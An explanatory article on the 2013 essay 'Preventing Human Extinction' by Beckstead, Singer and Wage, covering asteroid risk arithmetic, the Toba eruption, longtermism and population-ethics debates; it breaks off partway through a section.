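# "Preventing Human Extinction" (2013) by Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage

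## The 2013 essay and its opening case, an asteroid strike

*Preventing Human Extinction* is a short essay in which Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage (2013) argue that human extinction would be extremely bad, so reducing its chance even very slightly would be very good. They wrote it for general readers and built it around three cases: an asteroid strike, a prehistoric volcanic eruption and a child who would be born only to suffer. The essay appeared in August 2013 on a blog of the effective altruism movement. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, is dated 19 August and lists Singer as the poster.

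Effective altruism is a project and a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Its members choose careers and charities by how much they add to well-being worldwide, which can lead to unpopular advice. For instance, Boyer reports in *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives* that Singer advises against giving to art museums or to Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to sick children, because the money spent on one wish could often save a child's life.

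Singer, a professor of bioethics at Princeton, was by far the best known of the three, and his writing had helped inspire the movement. Wage took Singer's practical ethics class in 2009 and graduated in philosophy in 2012. He turned down a place at Oxford to work for a trading firm because he reasoned that he could give away more as a trader than as a professor. Boyer writes that Wage gave more than $100,000 in 2013. Beckstead earned his doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in 2013 with a thesis called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, and then became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the EA Forum's page *Nick Beckstead*, he had also pledged as a graduate student to give half his after-tax income to organisations fighting global poverty. All three therefore had a record of concern for the poor when they wrote about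 extinction.

Extinction risk is the probability that the human species dies out within a stated period, such as a century. Existential risk is a wider class that includes extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten humanity's entire future. The essay covers only extinction, but many later researchers estimate probabilities for the wider class, and the two kinds of estimate are easy to confuse. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5.

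### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument has six steps.

1. Humanity faces some risk of extinction over the next couple of centuries.
2. People can probably reduce that risk, because the safeguards they already have leave room for improvement.
3. The badness of a risk is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by how bad the outcome would be.
4. Extinction would be extremely bad, above all because there would be no future generations, who matter as much as the present one and could be far more numerous.
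5. Their absence is a real loss, because causing people to exist can benefit them.
6. Reducing the risk of extinction by even a very small amount would therefore be very good.

The asteroid serves the first three steps, the volcanic eruption the fourth and the suffering child the fifth.

Calling the reduction of extinction risk "very good" is a weaker claim than calling it "best", as Beckstead, Singer and Wage acknowledge. A reader in 2013 could accept all six steps of the argument and still give all their spare money to a malaria charity. The essay leaves open how high a priority reducing extinction risk should be, how much people should be prepared to spend on it, and how it fits alongside other good causes, such as helping the global poor. It also leaves open whether this work conflicts with ordinary humanitarian goals at all, or whether the best protection is simply to improve the lives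 of people alive today and let them solve the problem themselves. Singer returned to the question about the global poor in a 2021 column.

### Probability times badness

The essay opens with the asteroid that many scientists hold responsible for the extinction of the dinosaurs. Beckstead and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that humans will go extinct the same way. NASA had by then tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth. Early warning of a collision could leave time to push the asteroid off course. NASA had studied several ways of doing so, including a nuclear strike, and some of them seemed likely to work. Beckstead and colleagues put the odds of an extinction-sized asteroid hitting Earth this century "on the order of one in a million", without citing a source.

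Beckstead, Singer and Wage justify worrying about such small odds by comparing the asteroid to a nuclear reactor. No sane person, they write, would ignore the risk of a meltdown because its probability was only 1 in 1,000. They argue that people should reduce the risk of a catastrophic outcome where they can do so at an acceptable cost. The comparison slightly favors their argument, since the meltdown is a thousand times more likely than the asteroid strike, but the rule behind it, multiplying the probability of an outcome by its badness, applies to both.

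The authors never do the multiplication. For living people only, it is short:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 people = 8,000 expected deaths over the century

The figure of eight billion is roughly today's population and does not come from the essay. In 2013 the population was nearer seven billion. The expected loss averages 80 lives a year over a hundred years.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much it costs to prevent. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives two figures for comparison. Government programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million, while a donor to the most effective conventional charities can save one for about $3,500. Removing the whole extinction risk from asteroids would be worth $72 billion at the government value, but a donor could save the same 8,000 lives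 through those charities for $28 million. By Newberry's count, the asteroid search had cost about $600 million. If only people alive now are counted, a government should therefore be willing to pay for protection against extinction-sized asteroids, but an effective altruist should probably spend the money elsewhere. The reactor comparison cannot resolve this disagreement, which depends on what counts as "an acceptable cost".

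Smaller asteroids, between 1 and 10 kilometres across, pose a further problem. They would not be expected to end the species, but they hit far more often. Newberry puts the odds of such an impact at 1 in 5,000 per century, ignoring what astronomers have learned by searching, and the death toll at 1.9 billion, based on a 1992 NASA estimate that a quarter of humanity could die. That gives 380,000 expected deaths, nearly fifty times the figure for the extinction-sized asteroid. (Newberry then uses a 1 in 20 chance that early warning averts the damage, a placeholder for lack of evidence, and arrives at about $31,600 per life saved.) Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has much more reason to fear a catastrophe that most of humanity would survive than extinction. Extinction becomes the greater concern only when future generations are counted, so step 4 has to include them.

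### Asteroids since 2013

The essay's estimate of the odds now looks too high. Based on the historical record alone, the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres or more across hits Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million, close to the essay's figure. Astronomers' surveys have since lowered the estimate for the coming century to about 1 in 150 million. Newberry takes both numbers from *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. With the newer odds, the 8,000 expected deaths fall to about 53.

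Astronomers found the big asteroids, worked out their orbits, and learned that none was on course to hit Earth. Beckstead and colleagues list asteroid tracking among the things that have reduced the risk of extinction. They are right in the sense that a well-informed person should now give lower odds, but tracking alone would not have saved anyone if an asteroid had been on course. Both the 8,000 and the 53 also rest on the assumption that such an impact would kill everyone, and scientists do not agree that it would. Newberry assumes only that the chance is at least 1 in 100, given the range of environments people live in and the technology they have.

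The search for smaller bodies is far from finished. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, in its *Newsletter November 2026*, counts 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids, including 2,301 that were new that year. Yet astronomers have catalogued only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres across, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT. Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, blames a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes in ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). The essay had placed some hope in the B612 Foundation, a private group that had begun a project to find the remaining asteroids, but B612 never launched Sentinel, its planned space telescope. NASA's asteroid-hunting telescope, NEO Surveyor, was still under construction in October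 2026, when NASA (2026) reported that its sunshade was ready.

Efforts to deflect asteroids have gone better. In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across that circles a larger one called Didymos. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes. The European Space Agency's Hera probe has now photographed the result. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) describes a crater across the asteroid's entire width and a swarm of boulders, and reports that Dimorphos now tumbles instead of keeping one face towards Didymos.

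This is good evidence for Beckstead, Singer and Wage's optimism about small asteroids, but weak evidence about the kind they had in mind. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and nobody has tried to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear explosion.

### The other risks

Beckstead, Singer and Wage open with the asteroid, then immediately say that it is not the only threat and name four others: "bio-engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change, and dangerous future technologies". The essay does not mention artificial intelligence. It could only fall under "dangerous future technologies", which would equally cover machines nobody has yet imagined.

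Beckstead, Singer and Wage list things humanity has already done about these threats. Humanity survived the Cold War and cut its nuclear arsenals, built bunkers so that governments could keep working after a disaster, and set up programmes to watch for the spread of disease. It recognised climate change and made plans, though they call the response so far "lamentably inadequate". It also built institutions that make war less likely or help governments cope with a catastrophe. Their case for step 2 is that all of this could be improved, for example with stronger bunkers, wider disease surveillance and lower emissions. The argument is plausible but loose, because showing that a safeguard could improve does not show how much extinction risk the improvement would remove. They also concede that finding specific projects worth supporting remains a substantial challenge.

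For three of the four named risks, researchers have found it easier to describe a terrible catastrophe than complete extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and found that more than five billion people could die, which would still leave billions alive. Other modellers expect less soot in the atmosphere and a milder outcome. On climate change, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) object that scientists have hardly explored the worst cases. Opinion on engineered disease is more divided. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) thought extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century. In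 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

Concern has grown most about artificial intelligence, the vaguest item on the list. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Most of that comes from artificial intelligence, which he estimates at one in ten, or 100,000 times the essay's odds for the asteroid. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Many other researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely.

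These estimates are less reliable than the asteroid odds, which geologists can check by counting craters. For natural risks in general, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to argue that the probability of extinction from all natural causes combined is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, warns that even this evidence is limited, because early humans did not depend on a civilisation as fragile as the modern one. There is no comparable record for AI, and Ord offers the one in ten as a judgement about the right order of magnitude. If the true figure were one in a hundred and the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected loss among people now alive would fall from 800 million to 80 million. That error is far larger than anything at stake in the asteroid case, though 80 million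 is still an enormous number. Step 1 requires only "some risk", so it easily holds despite this uncertainty. But anyone who uses step 3 to decide where money should go will find that the largest expected losses come from the least certain probabilities.

### How much had anyone studied this?

Beckstead and colleagues also write that "surprisingly little work" had gone into understanding extinction risks. They say that there were a few books and papers, but that they knew of no in-depth, systematic analysis of the different strategies for reducing these risks. They suggest that a sensible first step is to investigate further or to support others who do.

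Others had already made similar arguments about asteroids. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner applied nearly the same rule, arguing that spending on prevention ought to equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* recounts the proposal and notes that the United States was then spending about $4 million a year on detection. Posner's rule goes further than the essay's because it yields a budget, whereas the essay does not address how much to spend. Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level impact. It argued, as the essay does, that although the probability may be very low, the expected value of prevention could be high because it includes all future lives. In 2010, the report *Defending Planet Earth* estimated that a survey of asteroids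 140 metres and larger, together with a deflection test, would cost $250 million a year. AI Impacts later reused this figure in *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*.

The narrower claim in "Preventing Human Extinction" holds up better. These works estimated the cost of defence against asteroids, the best understood of the threats. They did not rank it against bunkers, disease surveillance or arms control, as a donor would need. Bostrom wrote in the same year that the issues around extinction "remain poorly understood".

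The literature is much larger today. Ord compared the probabilities of the main risks in a book, and two edited volumes followed, *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020) sorted defences against extinction into three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads worldwide, and ensuring that some people survive. Researchers can use these layers to compare defences as different as a telescope and a bunker. Such comparisons also require probabilities, and for the human-made risks those still come mostly from expert judgement.

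## The Toba eruption, the value of future generations and the link to longtermism

Beckstead and colleagues accept that billions of people would probably die painfully if humanity went extinct, but they think the absence of future generations would be far worse. This is step 4 of their argument, and their second case supports it with an event from the past.

About 70,000 years ago the Toba volcano, in what is now Indonesia, produced an enormous eruption. Many scientists believed that it caused a "volcanic winter" and brought humans close to extinction. Beckstead and colleagues ask readers to suppose that this is true and to imagine that the eruption had killed everyone. About 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives have followed. They find it plausible to call the death and suffering from the eruption "trivial" compared with the loss of all those lives and of everything people have achieved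 in that time. The word is harsh, but even if a million people had been alive at the time, the world would have lost 100,000 later lives for each person killed.

They then apply the same reasoning to the present. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, but people could live on Earth for another billion years, about 14,000 times as long as the period since Toba. If people can settle space, the species may last much longer. The worst thing about extinction now would again be the lost opportunity.

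The asteroid sum, which came to 8,000 expected deaths for living people alone, can now take in future people. Suppose, cautiously, that the future holds only as many lives as the period since Toba:

1/1,000,000 × (8,000,000,000 + 100,000,000,000) people = 108,000 expected lives lost

Future people account for 100,000 of the total. The impact would prevent them from being born rather than kill them. With astronomers' newer odds of 1 in 150 million, the total falls to 720.

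Even with the larger figure, asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across would still be the greater worry. Newberry estimated 380,000 expected deaths from them, although they would leave most of humanity alive. Extinction-sized asteroids become the greater worry only if the future holds more than about 372 billion lives, which would take some 3,700 years at ten billion lives per century. A donor could also save 108,000 lives through the most effective charities for about $378 million, which is less than the asteroid search has cost. The case for treating extinction as special therefore depends on far more people living in the future than have lived so far.

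### Did Toba nearly end humanity?

The Toba eruption probably did not come close to wiping out humanity. In the 1990s, some researchers noticed that genetic estimates for the date of an ancient human population expansion fell near the date of the eruption. They proposed that a six-year volcanic winter had cut the species to about 10,000 people before it expanded. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *The so-called Toba bottleneck didn't happen*, calls the coincidence "only a small overlap between enormous confidence limits". He also points out that "effective population size", the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the same genetic variation, can be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of people alive, so a low figure does not show that few people survived.

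The most detailed climate record comes from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where mud settles in yearly layers. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) found a band of Toba ash 0.3 millimetres thick and studied the layers above it season by season. They infer a drought of less than two years and cooling of no more than about half a degree Celsius, within the region's normal climate variation over the surrounding 450 years. They conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, but they do not extend this conclusion to places buried under thick ash, such as parts of India.

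Even in India, people seem to have survived the eruption. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kind of stone tools in layers from before and after the eruption at Dhaba, in the north of the country. No human fossils from this period are known in India, so researchers can only infer that *Homo sapiens* made the tools. National Geographic (2018) reports that some groups in South Africa survived Toba and thrived afterwards, judging by the artefacts they left.

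The genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of 28 ancient people from southern Africa. They estimate that the effective population there was about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago, began to decline between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, and had reached about 10,000 by 20,000 years ago. That looks like a slow decline rather than a crash, although such methods tend to make a sudden drop look gradual. The ancestors of people outside Africa did go through a marked fall in population, which *The genomic history of the Middle East* dates to between 50,000 and 70,000 years ago for Middle Easterners, around the time that humans spread out of Africa. The researchers whom Hawks quotes attribute such a fall to the small number of people who left,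 not to mass death.

Arabia is a possible exception. Bretzke, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia*, found signs of people at a site in the United Arab Emirates from around 125,000 and 59,000 years ago, but none from the time between. Toba erupted during that gap, but the region was also becoming drier, which could explain the absence equally well.

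The newer evidence does not damage the thought experiment, which requires only that people were alive at the time of the eruption and that 100 billion have lived since. An imaginary plague at the same date would work equally well. But the evidence does remove the impression that humanity has already had a very narrow escape, which a reader might have taken as support for step 1 of the argument, the claim that there is some risk of extinction.

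### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar comparison in 1984, at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would agree that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit held that the difference between the second and third is far greater than the difference between the first and second.

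Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, puts numbers on this. Suppose that humanity would otherwise live on Earth for a billion years at a steady population of ten billion, for a total of ten billion billion years of human life. If the 99% war leaves 80 million survivors and their descendants recover within a thousand years, the war destroys just under 8,000 billion years of life. Killing the last 1% as well raises the loss to more than nine billion billion years, over a million times as much.

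Parfit's version isolates the effect of extinction better than the Toba example does, because his two wars kill nearly the same number of people and differ mainly in what comes afterwards. But it assumes that the survivors recover. If they never rebuilt, a war that killed 99% of people could be almost as bad as one that killed everyone.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage do not name Parfit in the essay, but Beckstead knew his work well. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, he thanked Parfit for "very helpful feedback" and Wage for written comments. That July he told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* was probably his favourite book of moral philosophy. Muehlhauser published the interview as *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*.

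### From the thesis to strong longtermism

Beckstead's thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, completed in May 2013, makes a far more ambitious claim than the essay. He concludes that, from a global perspective, what matters most is to do what is best for the "general trajectory" along which our descendants develop. He reasons that the expected value of the future is astronomically great because humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that some of the things people can do now would change its course by more than a ridiculously small amount.

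Like Beckstead's thesis, the essay holds that humanity's future could be long and enormously valuable, but it describes reducing extinction risk only as "very good" and does not rank it against other causes. It also covers only extinction, which is one of several ways humanity's trajectory could go wrong. As Muehlhauser summarises the thesis, humanity might survive but develop amid conflict and poor decisions, leading to a much less good future than it could have had. Beckstead therefore tells readers of the thesis to focus on changes of trajectory in general, not just on minimising existential risk.

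Beckstead also spends two chapters on very small probabilities, a topic the essay does not discuss. If value adds up without limit, a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh a certain benefit of ordinary size. He calls the extreme form of this view fanaticism, which holds that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Beckstead finds that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and he admits he has no solution.

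In the thesis, Beckstead also defends Period Independence, the assumption that the value a good period adds to history does not depend on what happens in other periods. The Toba comparison needs this assumption to apply to the present. Someone who rejects it could agree that the 100 billion lives since Toba mattered enormously, yet say that the next 100 billion would add less because so much good has already happened. Beckstead's reply, which he explained to Muehlhauser, is a story in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid deflection system for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a distant people, a great many of whom had wonderful lives long ago, planted life on Earth. Beckstead argues that it would be unreasonable for the leaders to decide that the system now matters much less. The example is persuasive, though he concedes that every view he tested has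 implausible implications.

*The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues for the ranking that the essay leaves out. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong version, on which the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They claim that in the most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

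Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good in the near term is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for around $4,000. They argue that the best ways of helping the far future do many times more good, largely because so many people could live in it. In their most modest scenario, humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century, for a total of 100 trillion future lives. Using that figure in the essay's asteroid calculation gives an expected loss of 100 million lives. If people settle the Milky Way, the total rises to 10³⁶ lives, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of this would far outweigh every smaller scenario. The possibility of settling space, which the essay mentions in one sentence, would then matter more than everything else in its calculations. Greaves and MacAskill address this difficulty and acknowledge that their argument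 may fail without a controversial assumption about tiny probabilities. They also consider ways of improving the future other than preventing extinction.

They name work by Bostrom (2003) and Beckstead (2013) as precedents, and the phrase they quote from Beckstead, "what matters most", comes from his thesis. This is evidence that the thesis influenced strong longtermism, but not that the essay did. The essay is better understood as an early popular version of part of the same case, written so that readers could accept it without accepting the ranking.

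### How much future is there to save?

Readers who imagine humanity dying out at Toba know that it would otherwise have survived the next 70,000 years, but nobody knows whether it will survive the next billion. An extinction prevented this century might happen in the next one, and the philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High Risk, Low Reward* how much this affects the value of preventing it.

He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life is worth v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

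v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4v. Getting through the present century is worth slightly more, v/r, because it secures that century's own value as well as the chance of later ones. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr, so the gain is

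fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's extinction risk gains 0.5v, where v is the value of one century, whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. At 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, while at 2% it adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only v.

A billion years is therefore a very optimistic figure to use. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that existential risk would have to stay at roughly one or two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Ord puts this century's risk at one in six. If it stayed there, the expected future would hold about five more centuries, or 50 billion lives at ten billion per century. The asteroid sum's figure of 100 billion future lives, which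 looked cautious, would then be about double the expected number.

The essay's conclusion mostly holds despite this. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth a tenth of a century of human life, or about a billion lives, which is certainly "very good". The claim that reducing the risk by "even a very small amount" would be very good is harder to defend. If humanity were otherwise certain to have 100 trillion future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 100 of them in expectation, but at a constant risk of 20% per century, the same reduction would save a twentieth of a life.

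Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the larger estimates. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, the gain rises to fv/r. A 10% cut is then worth 50v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.5v when the risk is 20%. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by 10% in all of them, rather than just this one, gains only about 0.56v when the risk is 20%.

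The most promising reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Perhaps humanity is passing through a dangerous period, with powerful new technologies and little experience of managing them, and will be much safer if it survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this the "time of perils". Thorstad's figures show what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then falls:

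| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain is enormous only if the dangerous period is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts both conditions, arguing that the technologies that make the present dangerous will keep improving and that nobody has explained in detail how humanity would become wise enough to control them. One economic argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he replies that safety technology can create new dangers. For example, a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. He leaves aside the suggestion that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period by placing civilisation under a single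 authority able to manage the risks.

Even if Thorstad's doubts are justified, they may not be enough. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that his result requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero. The table supports this. The best case is worth 160v, so even a 1% chance of it contributes 1.6v, which is 16 times what the simple model gives. But this reply relies on a small chance of a very large future to restore the astronomical numbers, so anyone who uses it needs an answer to the problem that Beckstead could not solve in his thesis.

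### Would a long future be a good one?

Beckstead and colleagues end the essay by saying that humanity has made great moral and intellectual progress over the last couple of centuries, and that there is "every reason to hope" this will continue and accelerate. Pettigrew asks what follows if progress might not continue. He imagines four futures: a billion happy years, a billion years of misery, early extinction, and a middling future that is by far the most likely. He treats the misery as exactly as bad as the happiness is good, but a thousand times less likely. A donation to prevent extinction makes the happy future slightly more probable. It also raises the probability of the miserable future, by a third as much, because an attempt to secure a long and happy future may produce a long but miserable one.

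An ordinary expected value calculation still favours the donation. But Pettigrew argues that people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A risk-averse person might prefer a guarantee of seeing 35 new bird species to a 50% chance of seeing 100, and few people would call that irrational. With that degree of risk aversion, the small added chance of misery counts over 300 times as heavily as the larger added chance of happiness. The donor should then rank doing nothing above preventing extinction, and a painless end to humanity above both.

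Pettigrew extends this to people who are not cautious themselves. He compares them to the leader of a roped party of eight climbers who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section but cannot consult the others. If three of the eight would rather turn back, he thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone making a decision that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He recognises that many readers will take his conclusion as proof that his reasoning is flawed, and he examines how they might resist it.

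One weak point is the assumption about what the donation does, and Pettigrew calls his probabilities speculative. If preventing extinction raised the chance of each long future in proportion to how likely it already was, nearly all of the increase would go to the middling future, and the same cautious donor would favour survival. The disagreement therefore depends on whether efforts to keep humanity alive make terrible futures disproportionately more likely. Continued moral progress would be a reason to doubt that they do, but Beckstead and colleagues support their hope with only two centuries of history, which is limited evidence about the next billion years.

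Beckstead, Singer and Wage also count only human lives. They mention that whatever ended humanity might end all other life too, but they give no value to the animals that would die or to those that humans would otherwise raise and kill. This omission is surprising from Singer, who became famous for arguing in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that animal suffering matters as much as similar human suffering. Greaves and MacAskill also set farm animals aside, to avoid having to compare species. Counting animals could change the result in either direction, depending on how future people treat them and how many they keep.

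## The child born to suffer and whether existence can benefit a person

The Toba comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks that people who never exist have lost nothing. Beckstead and colleagues themselves state the objection that if people never exist, there is no "them" for non-existence to be bad for, so causing people to exist cannot benefit them. On this view, extinction would be bad only for people alive today and those who are going to exist anyway.

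They reply with the essay's third case. A woman knows that if she conceives during the next few months, her child will suffer from several painful diseases and die very young. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. Existence would be bad for this child, so causing someone to exist can harm them.
2. Suppose that causing someone to exist can never benefit them.
3. Every child might turn out to be miserable. Having a child would then always risk a harm, with no possible benefit to outweigh it, so it would be wrong.
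4. But having children is not wrong if the parents can reasonably expect them to be happy and nobody else suffers as a result.
5. Therefore, causing someone to exist can benefit them.

They infer from this that it is good to ensure our descendants exist, as long as those descendants have a reasonable chance of happy and fulfilling lives.

### What it means for existence to be good for someone

The sick child is an effective example because the objection, taken literally, applies to that child too. If the woman waits, the sick child never exists, so there is nobody for whom non-existence is better. Anyone who says that existence cannot benefit people because nobody would miss out must also say that it cannot harm the sick child, which hardly anyone believes.

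Existence can be a harm or a benefit to a person if "good for a person" does not have to mean "better for that person than not existing". Johann Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, adopts Jeff McMahan's suggestion that existence is good for a person if the good things in that person's life outweigh the bad, and bad for the person if the bad things outweigh the good. Parfit took a similar position in a paper published after his death.

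On this reading, existence can benefit a person. Frick accepts this but denies that the benefit gives anyone a reason to create that person. Beckstead, Singer and Wage go directly from "existence can benefit people" to "it is good to ensure that they exist", and most of the philosophical disagreement is about that inference.

### The procreation asymmetry

The procreation asymmetry is the claim that we have reason not to create a miserable life but no matching reason to create a happy one. The philosopher Jan Narveson first discussed it in 1967, and many people find it obvious. A couple do something terrible if they knowingly conceive a child who will live in agony, but they seem to do nothing wrong if they choose not to have a happy child. John Broome, a philosopher who spent almost fifteen years arguing against this intuition, admitted that he still felt it. He also pointed out that when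 we judge the value of safer roads, we count the people saved but ignore their descendants.

It is unclear how many people share the intuition. In 2020 Dean Spears reported that nearly three-quarters of participants in an experiment saw a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy. Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that confounding factors make the study invalid.

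The asymmetry is also hard to justify. One explanation, which Parfit considered and rejected, is that only people who actually live at some time count. Frick shows the problem by imagining someone who must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If they create J, only J's suffering counts, so they should have created K, and if they create K, they should have created J. Either choice is therefore wrong, although creating J is plainly less bad.

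"Preventing Human Extinction" objects that the asymmetry would make it wrong to have children. The philosopher Nils Holtug has applied the same reasoning to the whole species. Among billions of future people, a few would be miserable, and under the asymmetry their misery would count against creating the whole group, while the happiness of the rest would count for nothing.

### Benatar's case against having children

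Beckstead and colleagues acknowledge that some pessimists, such as Arthur Schopenhauer and the South African philosopher David Benatar, accept this conclusion. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence harms everyone, not only the unlucky, because every life contains some pain. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over even a very happy life, while the happy life has no advantage over never existing.

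Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds a flaw in this argument. He considers lives made up of two equal periods, with a well-being score for each period. Benatar says that a life of mild pleasure without pain, scoring 1 and 1, is no worse than never existing. A life scoring 5 and −1 seems better than that, because the first period gains four points and the second loses only two. If so, the second life cannot be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth suffering a little at one time for greater happiness at another.

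Singer had discussed Benatar's book in an earlier column, which asked whether it would be wrong for everyone to agree to be the last generation. WORLD's *To breed or not to breed?* quotes his answer: "In my judgment, for most people, life is worth living." Its columnist sampled about a tenth of the 1,155 comments on Singer's column and found that slightly over half more or less agreed with Benatar. Commenters are not representative, but the fourth premise, that having children is not wrong, is evidently less secure than it looks.

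### Keeping the asymmetry without Benatar's conclusion

Frick defends the asymmetry by comparing having children to making promises. People have reason not to make a promise they cannot keep, but no reason to make one merely because they could keep it. He thinks that, similarly, our reasons to make people happy depend on those people existing. He expresses this as a single requirement that anyone who creates a person must make sure that the person's life is at least worth living. The woman in the essay cannot give her child such a life, so she can comply only by not conceiving. Someone who could have a happy child can comply by having the child or by having none, and so has no reason to prefer having the child.

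He then has to explain why having children is not wrong. His analogy is a tennis professional who plays an amateur, where losing would be humiliating but winning would bring no glory. The professional will certainly lose some points, but this is no reason to refuse the match, because winning enough of the others prevents defeat. Similarly, the good things in a life do not count in favour of creating it, but they can cancel the bad things. Other reasons can then decide the matter, such as the professional's wish to raise money for charity or the parents' wish for someone to love.

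While the tennis analogy deals with pain in an otherwise good life, the essay's third premise concerns the risk that a whole life will be miserable. Frick considers a hard case in which one sperm in 1,000 carries a condition that makes life not worth living. Parents cannot tell the unlucky child that he had a 999 in 1,000 chance of a good life, because a different sperm would have produced a different child. Frick answers that a ban on having children would certainly place a heavy burden on parents, and that this burden can outweigh a very small risk to any possible child. If so, the third premise is false, because it assumes that only a benefit to the child could justify the risk.

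Mogensen offers a different reason to reject Holtug's argument. Compare three worlds, again with scores for lifetime well-being:

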